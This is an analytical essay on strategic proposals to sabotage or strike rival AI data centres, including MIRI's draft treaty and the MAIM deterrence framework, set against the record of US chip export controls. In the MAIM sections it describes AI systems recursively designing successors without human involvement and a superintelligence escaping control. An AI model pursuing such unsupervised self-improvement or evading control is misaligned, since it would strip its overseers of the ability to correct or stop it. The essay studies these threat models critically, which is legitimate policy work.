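# Proposals to sabotage or strike rival AI data centres if export controls fail

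## What chip controls deny, and what would count as failure

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China to limit the AI systems that Chinese companies and the Chinese state can build. A small body of strategic writing addresses what a government should do if such restrictions fail, and some of the answers involve attacking the data centres where a rival trains its AI. The attack could be a cyber operation, covert sabotage that passes for ordinary failure or stays unattributed, or a kinetic strike, which uses physical force such as missiles, drones or bombs. The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), dates from March 2025 and treats the threat of sabotage as deterrence between rivals. Anyone who argues that attack should follow failed controls needs to explain what the controls were for and what would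 count as failure.

### The chips and who can make them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the model's output fits its data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would have needed nearly 2,900 years. Meta used about 16,000 of them for a few months. Developers have since trained much larger models.

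Policy writers call this processing power "compute", and they call a large group of linked chips used to train one system a "training cluster". The chips must constantly exchange partial results, so even fast chips are idle much of the time if the connections between them are slow.

Few companies can supply the parts. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly enough, and only three large firms make HBM in quantity. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In a 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said China still could not produce 5-nanometre chips at scale and had almost no domestic supply of HBM. The committee wants tighter controls, and much of its evidence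 comes from press reports and indictments, but here it claims only that China lacks the machines, not the engineers or the money.

### How the controls work, and what they are for

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It lists goods by technical threshold, and a company must apply for a licence to send a listed good to a restricted destination. Under a "presumption of denial" the bureau refuses nearly every application, while under case-by-case review it may approve one. The rules also cover goods made abroad with American tools or software, so they can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and never ships through the United States.

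The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips, as well as the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for the Chinese market. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls, and in January 2025 it told chip factories to check more carefully whose designs they were making. That month it also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned of resentment among allies such as Poland and the Baltic states. The Trump administration abandoned the rule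 in May 2025.

The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines out of China, and that ban has held. Most Chinese factories could still buy older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. According to the House Select Committee, China's share of ASML's sales of those older machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, when China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment.

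The official statements of purpose are narrower than the strategic literature might suggest, and none of those described here names a level of AI capability that China must never reach. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rules by pointing to weapons programmes, military decision-making and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips, where it had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. The latest statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as closing a route around existing restrictions and keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" in that title covers AI hardware in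 general. Elsewhere the word superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.)

Chip controls protect a lead by slowing the rival, and they can do that even if some chips leak through, provided they still delay the rival by months. Stopping a rival altogether is much harder, because a single adequate cluster is enough to defeat that aim, whoever made the chips. American policy has never quite settled between the two aims. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, found it unresolved whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions in which it develops. Until that is resolved, "failure" has no fixed meaning, since a smuggled shipment that would be a tolerable loss if the aim is to slow the rival could be a breach if the aim is to stop it.

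### Five ways the controls can fail

Smuggling is the most visible way around the controls. Buyers set up front companies, ship through a third country and relabel the goods. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, some of which warehouse workers had relabelled under an invented brand. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers, with dummy machines left behind to deceive auditors. Both figures come from the House Select Committee, and the second is an unproven allegation. Court cases are also a poor measure of total smuggling because they cover only what investigators found. Investigators may have found more in 2026 because smuggling grew or because they looked harder. The committee cites reporting that DeepSeek,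 a leading Chinese AI developer, was building a model on "several thousand" of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no licence allows into China. A US official confirmed to Reuters that the company was using such chips.

A Chinese company can also rent the chips abroad, and until November 2026 it could usually do so lawfully, because the controls governed where a chip went but mostly not who used it over the internet. According to reports collected by the House Select Committee, the technology company Alibaba trained its latest models in South-East Asian data centres, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. The B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, does a little over twice the arithmetic of an H200, so ByteDance's rented capacity in Malaysia matched roughly 80,000 H200s.

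Washington moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-headquartered buyers. The rule took effect on November 19, too recently for anyone to know how much rented compute it will remove. Tang and Tran had warned in February that closing one channel tends to push demand into another. If renting gets harder, smuggling becomes more profitable. They also noted that a customer can split a large job across many rentals,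 each too small to draw a provider's scrutiny.

Domestic production would be the most lasting kind of failure, since export licences and customs checks do not apply to chips that China makes for itself. It is also the kind for which the evidence of a shortfall is strongest. US officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The House Select Committee cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that China's HBM output in 2026 would support about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to some 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s. ByteDance's Malaysian build-out alone comes to roughly half of that total, after allowing for the B200 being somewhat weaker than the B300. Past output has also relied partly on evasion, with TSMC making nearly three million components for a Chinese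 design firm that diverted them to Huawei. But Chinese-made equipment rose from 25 to 35 percent of the semiconductor equipment in use in China between 2024 and 2025, according to figures from Chinese media that the committee cites.

More efficient training methods lower the amount of compute that a given result requires. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so captures some of the benefit of the work that went into the stronger model. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure the House Select Committee repeats. Neither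 number measures how much compute the developers saved. American companies can use better methods too, and they have more chips to use them on. Efficiency therefore eventually brings any fixed level of capability within a rival's reach, which undermines a policy of stopping the rival, but it does much less to narrow the gap between the two sides. Distillation is limited in a similar way because it needs a stronger model to copy.

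The last kind of failure occurs when the government that imposed the controls relaxes them. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China, and three months later it let them resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, which Tang and Tran describe as about six times as powerful as the H20. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets Washington collect a 25 percent tariff. Some researchers estimated that these terms would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice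 the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

Far fewer chips than that arrived, because Beijing held up the orders by requiring approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission for every purchase. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If so, reluctance on his part did not cause the delay. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites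 the Financial Times. Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips kept in Hong Kong, off the mainland. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them could repeat the 2024 Llama run in three or four months.

Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensed Chinese sales made up a little over 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, which was $107.6 billion, and came to slightly less than the value of the servers in the Super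 Micro indictment. As of early December 2026, January's licensing policy remains in effect, Nvidia is shipping nothing under it, and the rules on renting are stricter than ever. The controls have both loosened and tightened within a year, so a Chinese planner would be unwise to count on either.

### Controls that weaken on their own

Smuggling and relaxation both depend on somebody's decision, but controls can also fail more slowly, with no change of policy. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), an economic study from the research organisation RAND, models what happens after one developer has demonstrated a dangerous capability and governments try to keep it from others. ("Counterproliferation" comes from nuclear policy and means preventing the spread of a weapon or countering it once it has spread.) Each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with the cost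 of getting it. That cost falls as hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As it falls, more actors find the capability worth getting, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the governments will allow to have it. The controls fail when policing that gap costs more than the governments can sustain.

Sytsma concludes that three conditions must hold at once for that to happen, and that policy can influence two of them. Failure is therefore likely over time but not automatic, since preventing any one of the conditions prevents the collapse. According to the study, governments can postpone it with export controls and rules on cloud access, which make acquisition more expensive. Enforcement methods whose own cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises can extend the delay. Sytsma would use that time to build defences at later stages,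 above all controls on the specific inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm. For a biological weapon, those would include laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the models themselves have become common.

The model fits some adversaries better than others. Higher prices deter an actor for whom the capability is barely worth the cost, such as a criminal group or a small state. A government that regards AI as central to its future power will pay whatever is asked. Where chip controls work against China, they do so by limiting how much compute it can get in a given year, since they can hardly make AI not worth pursuing. The study's more general lesson still applies, that controls of this kind hold for a limited period and strategists should plan for their erosion from the start. If a strategy makes that erosion the condition for an attack, the condition will almost certainly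 be met.

### Leakage and decisive advantage

The evidence above plainly shows that the chip controls leaked. Arguments for attacking a data centre depend on a different claim, the forecast that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. This is a lead so large that one state could dominate the others before they caught up, perhaps through superintelligence, or through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. The arguments need this forecast because the harm they weigh against the risk of war is domination by a rival, and a few billion dollars' worth of smuggled servers falls far short of that.

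Leaks in chip controls would give a rival a decisive advantage only if several further conditions held, and each is open to dispute. The leaked chips must work together, since 10,000 processors scattered among cloud customers do not make a training cluster. The system trained on them must be better than what the other side already has. The lead must last long enough to use, and the state that holds it must be able to turn it into military or economic power. A rival might also gain a decisive advantage without any leaks, by finding a much better training method.

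China's handling of the H200 shows how hard the forecast is. An essay in Lawfare, a journal of law and national security, takes Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI, since it was turning away chips better than its own. That inference is reasonable, but the same conduct would also suit a government preparing for a longer race and accepting a slower year now for a supply that Washington can't cut off later. The House Select Committee quotes a Chinese industry official who said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". Every shipment figure above is compatible with both readings. Chip counts can't settle what a government intends, and they are weak evidence of how close it is to success.

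Timing also determines whether an attack is pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive attack responds to a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, such as enemy forces about to move. A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that may arise later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is the usual example, since the reactor was not yet running and Iraq had no bomb. An attack on a training cluster would normally be preventive, because a model poses no threat until it has been trained and put to use. A government might call the attack pre-emptive if it believed that a particular training run was weeks away from producing a decisive system, but it would need to know a great deal about that run to justify the belief.

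An attack can be illegal but still legitimate, in the sense that the relevant audiences, such as allies, neutral states and the attacker's own public, accept it as justified. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without authority from the UN Security Council, an independent international commission judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. An attacker who could show that it had first tried export controls might hope for a similar verdict, even though the UN Charter does not permit force on the grounds that export controls have failed.

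## 2023 to 2025: strikes proposed as enforcement of a ban on large training runs

The first well-known proposal to bomb data centres came from outside the debate about China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, thinks that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so it makes no difference to him whether Americans or Chinese build it. In March 2023, a week after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky 2023) argued that governments should stop large training runs altogether.

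### Yudkowsky's sequence

Yudkowsky wanted the enforcing states to begin with their own projects. Governments would shut down every large cluster and every large training run, then cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. They would immediately make international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and would track every AI chip sold. Finally, if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

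Under Yudkowsky's proposal, building a cluster would trigger the attack, which makes it preventive because it could come before any training had begun. He included no sanctions, ultimatum or covert sabotage between tracking the chips and bombing the building. The omission may mean little, since he was writing a magazine article rather than a draft treaty, but later versions of the argument add intermediate steps.

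Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on training compute to fall as training methods became more efficient. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report that contains a full draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to have the same effect. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many operations in three days. Air strikes might conceivably enforce a ban on a few dozen giant buildings, but not on server rooms. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

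### From an article to a treaty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would forbid anyone to hold more than eight top-end chips without oversight, and would have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", a phrase quoted in Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The proposal now included sabotage as well as air strikes, which would be non-nuclear. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, limits the use of force to cases where a state presses ahead despite international pressure. It also says that coalition members should make the threat clear beforehand, so that nobody blunders into a war.

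The same site carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are not experts in international law. The treaty would create an agency under a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need only a majority. Two months later Scher and colleagues proposed a council that would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. They reason that no agreement can work without the two countries that lead in AI.

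Under the November draft, members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Meta's largest Llama run of 2024 used nearly 40 times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The chips ByteDance was deploying in Malaysia amount to roughly 5,000 times that limit. States outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial if they tried to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, the standard Washington used against China until January 2026.

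If denial fails, members would turn to diplomacy, trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to change a regime or take territory. Of MIRI's proposals, this one most plainly provides for attack if controls fail.

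However, members could skip the earlier steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", which the design makes fairly likely. Scher and colleagues let existing chips keep running under supervision because they are useful, but acknowledge the worry that a state might break the agreement and build a superintelligence before others could react. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade or more.

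Under the draft, inspecting a suspect site requires the consent of the whole council, including both Washington and Beijing, but a single member state with "credible evidence" can attack it. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so either power could probably block a finding against itself. Members would also assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was aimed at superintelligence.

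### What a general rule changes

A government that enforced such a ban would have given up its own large training runs, so it could not be using force to win the AI race. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The target could also avoid a strike by joining the ban and accepting inspection, which would let it keep its chips and leave it no worse placed than its attacker.

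Washington limits the chips that Chinese companies may buy but lets American companies train the largest systems they can afford. An attack meant to make up for the failure of those controls would protect the attacker's advantage. Anyone who cites Yudkowsky in support of such an attack leaves out his premise that the ban on large training runs would apply to every country, including the attacker.

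The draft's equal rules would still leave states in unequal positions. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training by mid-2025, and the draft would let their owners keep running them. Members could sell each other chipmaking equipment only with the council's consensus, so a country without advanced factories would need American and Chinese consent to equip one. The drafters modelled much of their text on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has caused resentment for half a century over a similar division between the nuclear powers and everyone else.

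### The risk of nuclear war

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to run some risk of such an exchange if that reduced the risk of large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his own policy was likely to cause. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a 2025 review of the book, made the same objection. The reviewer did not believe, for example, that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

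The If Anyone Builds It site replies that leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to defy a ban, since a superintelligence would kill them too. It notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on its enemies. It argues that even an unconvinced leader would hesitate to take on a coalition of countries such as the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and that if a limited strike did lead to war, saving the human race ought to justify it.

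That answer is reasonable for an easy case, in which the coalition already includes the two countries best placed to build a superintelligence and holds the largest nuclear arsenals. If China or Russia refused, a clear warning from the rest would help much less, and the critics' concern about escalation would apply.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing the ban, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The book also says humanity has done a pretty good job of managing nuclear proliferation for eighty years. By the ban's standard, that record is a failure. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb, and they consider even one superintelligence too many.

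How much risk of war seems worth taking depends on how dangerous AI is thought to be. If extinction is nearly certain once someone builds a superintelligence, almost any lesser risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues think the danger is grave, but they base their public case on a lower figure, the chance of around 10 percent that many experts give for AI causing human extinction. That figure covers all future AI development, so destroying one data centre would remove only part of the risk, and perhaps only until the owner rebuilt. If a strike cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point but carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, it would make sense only to someone who thought extinction more than twice as bad as the war. People who give great weight to future generations may well think it far worse. But a government would have to trust both numbers, and nobody can reliably estimate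 either.

### States that never agreed

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one early reader of Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that his proposal went considerably beyond an enforceable treaty, because he would attack countries whether or not they had signed. Another reader accepted that Israel had been right to order one past attack, but thought a standing agreement to bomb would be inflammatory and unprecedented. This reader pointed out that states had sometimes used force to stop nuclear proliferation, but had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

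The historical cases in MIRI's own draft support that second objection. Scher and colleagues list the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. In all three, governments acted against a weapons programme without relying on a treaty clause that authorised force against non-members in advance.

Under the draft, a state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain open to attack afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members need only assist, or not impede, reasonable measures by others to enforce the ban on outsiders. Members would also promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate for it. An outsider would not have made that promise, and its allies might not have either.

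The drafters answer that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, so stopping it is self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The answer works to the extent that self-defence does not require the other side's consent. But it also means that the agreement adds nothing to anyone's right to strike a non-member. The case then depends on whether an unfinished training run can count as something like an armed attack. Governments had not tested that legal claim even when data centres came under fire in a war in March 2026.

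Transformer's *Book Review*, which is otherwise critical of Yudkowsky and Soares, offers them a different defence. The reviewer argues that the threat of military force backs all international agreements, and that Yudkowsky and Soares should have said so. This is truer of some agreements than of others. Few people expect air strikes over a breach of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, for example. The argument is also weaker for states that never joined the agreement.

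A ban meant to last for decades would need a credible threat for just as long, and Reason objects that this would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring powers, but think a private race would be worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also mention gentler ways to enforce the agreement between the two leading powers, such as giving each one switches inside the other's clusters that would permanently shut off the chips. They left these measures out of the draft, although switches that both sides had agreed to would answer the consent objection far better than bombing would, at least between members.

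### Sabotage without a treaty

Rivals could also threaten each other's projects without any agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025), a MIRI research agenda, calls this regime "Threat of Sabotage" and likens it to MAIM, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had proposed two months earlier. Each state limits its AI development because it expects the others to sabotage any project that goes too far. The attacks might escalate from cyber operations and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

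For this to work, a state must be able to detect and disable a dangerous project in less than the "breakout time", which is how long the rival needs to advance secretly past the permitted level. Security must keep terrorists from stealing a model but still let a rival government watch and interfere. The victim also learns what to fix from each successful attack, so Barnett and Scher wonder whether attackers would eventually run out of methods. States could widen the margin by allowing one another to monitor their projects, or by dismantling some of their data centres. If they did enough of this, the regime would resemble the supervised halt that Barnett and Scher originally wanted.

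They do not endorse the unsupervised version, which they call reckless. They rate its risk of war as high and that of a coordinated halt as low. The low rating is hard to reconcile with the agreement that both men helped to draft six months later, which provides for military strikes. The rating is defensible only if nearly every state capable of building a superintelligence joins. Another worry they have about mutual sabotage is that the United States and China might both rush ahead for commercial reasons and build a system that neither could control, even if each could be sure that the other would not seek a decisive advantage.

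## March 2025: sabotage proposed as deterrence between rivals

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which named the regime that Barnett and Scher called reckless. They consider it much safer than Barnett and Scher do. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They published the paper partly to oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A congressional commission had proposed the project a few months earlier, and the idea was gaining ground in Washington. Fortune (2025) reported their warning that such a project could backfire.

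Hendrycks and colleagues expected that if a state tried to use AI to get permanently ahead of everyone else, rivals would disable its AI project. They call such an attack "maiming". The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it afterwards.

### Why a rival would intervene

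The argument starts with a state that is close to building a superintelligence and will either keep control of it or lose control. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the paper, a state that keeps control can undermine its rivals' security, while one that loses control endangers every country, including its own. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project even without knowing which will happen.

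In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), an interview for Lawfare's podcast, Hendrycks said that a controlled superintelligence might make the oceans transparent, so that its owner could find enemy nuclear submarines, or produce a missile defence that worked. Either would threaten a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, on which MAD depends. Even a superintelligence would need factories and time to turn a design into a deployed system. But a rival's generals would have to be confident that no such breakthrough was coming, and Hendrycks doubts that they could be.

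*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, argues that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. It adds that even allies would have cause for alarm, because a system that escaped control would threaten them too.

The authors' main candidate for deterrence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks asked his interviewer to imagine 100,000 copies of an AI as good as a top researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. In theory, they would do the work of ten million people, compared with the research staff of about 200 he estimated OpenAI had at the time. The comparison overstates the gain, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments that need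 chips, and the copies would need chips too. Still, a much smaller speed-up could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

Some dangerous AI capabilities would not provoke sabotage between great powers. Hendrycks gave the example of an AI with expert knowledge of viruses, which would frighten the US and Chinese governments mainly because terrorists might get it. He thought the two governments would have good reason to cooperate over this, as they had over biological weapons. The place of chip controls in the strategy depends on this distinction.

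### Why the project would be exposed

For the threat to work, rivals must be able to find the project and damage it. Finding it looks easy. Hendrycks said that satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He described American AI companies as largely transparent to Chinese intelligence.

Protecting the project looks hard. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They also note that the data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, out of reach of conventional weapons. A government could fix some of this, but doing so would take money and time away from the race it was trying to win. The original paper similarly argues that burying a large cluster would add years to construction, throughout which rivals could interfere.

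The argument that data centres are vulnerable to attack is stronger than the argument that rivals can tell what they are being used for. A satellite can show that a cluster exists, but not whether its chips are serving customers or running AI that designs its own successors. Chip controls may have made monitoring harder, because Chinese companies now rent abroad some of the compute that Washington would want to watch, as ByteDance does in Malaysia. A maiming attack there would damage a cloud provider's property in a country that is not party to the dispute.

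### How the threat would deter

MAD deters by punishment, since the attacker expects devastating retaliation, while MAIM works mostly by denial, convincing a government that its project will fail. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Time article that introduced the strategy to a general audience, did say that a destabilising project should "provoke retaliation". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja specified that rivals would disable the project when they saw it as an imminent threat, whether or not its owner had attacked anyone.

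Deterrence by denial uses the threat of sabotage to lower *p*, a government's chance of finishing an AI project before rivals disable it. If the government values AI dominance at *V* and the project costs *C*, the project is worth starting only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. If dominance is worth ten times the cost, rivals have to keep the chance of success below 10 percent. If it is worth a thousand times the cost, they have to keep it below 0.1 percent, which would be very hard to do through hacking and espionage. The more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the harder it is to deter by denial alone, as critics argued later in 2025.

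Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default and needs no treaty. States only have to recognise the position they are in. The likely result is a stalemate in which nobody bids for dominance and superintelligence is delayed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical critique of the AI race, agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, while a race speeds them up.

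The threat is meant to apply to both sides. The Time article first describes Washington threatening cyberattacks to stop Beijing when it is on the verge of superintelligence, then describes Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin doing the same to the United States. American companies had the most advanced systems and most of the chips in 2025, so the more likely target was American. MAIM as first proposed was therefore largely a warning to Washington that rivals would sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI.

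It is less clear whether this is also a recommendation. In a list of questions and answers at the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, but they want governments to improve their ability to carry them out. The Time article says the United States must make clear that it will respond to a rival's destabilising project, and should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend preparing and threatening attacks that they hope nobody will carry out. Nuclear strategists have long taken that position, but it commits the government to attacking if the threat fails, because rivals will not be deterred by a threat they know to be empty.

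### The escalation ladder

The paper ranks the possible responses by severity, as Cold War strategists did with the steps towards nuclear war. Espionage comes first, because a government has to know what a rival is doing before it can decide whether to stop it. Next is covert sabotage of the training project, followed by overt cyberattacks to disrupt it. If these fail, leaders may consider a physical attack on the data centre. In the worst case, states could move to wider hostilities and threaten targets unrelated to AI.

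The less severe steps have precedents. Barnett and Scher mention Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear programme. Neither case was mutual, because Germany was already at war with the Allies and North Korea could not do the same to American laboratories. The cyber operations also did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

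Covert sabotage is an awkward means of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government no matter who carries it out. That is plausible if the government already expects interference. But they also want early attacks to signal that a line has been crossed. A single operation will rarely stay secret and also send that warning, because the target may blame its own engineers for a failed training run.

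Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". Hendrycks went further in his interview with Frazier and colleagues, calling them "pretty needless" and extremely escalatory, given what cyberattacks could do. The paper differs sharply from the MIRI proposals in this respect. But the argument still relies partly on the possibility of bombing, because Hendrycks and Khoja cite the difficulty of protecting large buildings from conventional weapons as evidence that states can be stopped. That difficulty is relevant only if a rival might one day use such weapons.

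The claim that kinetic attacks are unnecessary also depends on cyberattacks continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* discusses what would happen if leading AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their security.

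Supporters also disagree on whether to call maiming preventive or pre-emptive. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter calls it preventive, while Hendrycks and Khoja write of pre-emption and imminent threats. They also say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. An attack at the start would therefore be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

### Keeping the threat stable

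To keep such a standoff from turning into a war, the paper recommends that the governments involved make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that each side knows what the other might do and does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger attack. It also recommends that they improve their cyber capabilities so that they have options between bombing and doing nothing.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want large AI data centres built in remote places, so that a physical attack would harm fewer people. They take the idea from nuclear strategy, in which "city avoidance" meant aiming at military bases instead of cities. Distance would help even in a cyberattack. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that disrupting a data centre's power would be much more provocative if a city depended on the same supply. He did not mention that remote siting could also make an attack more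 likely, because a leader may be readier to order a strike that would kill few civilians.

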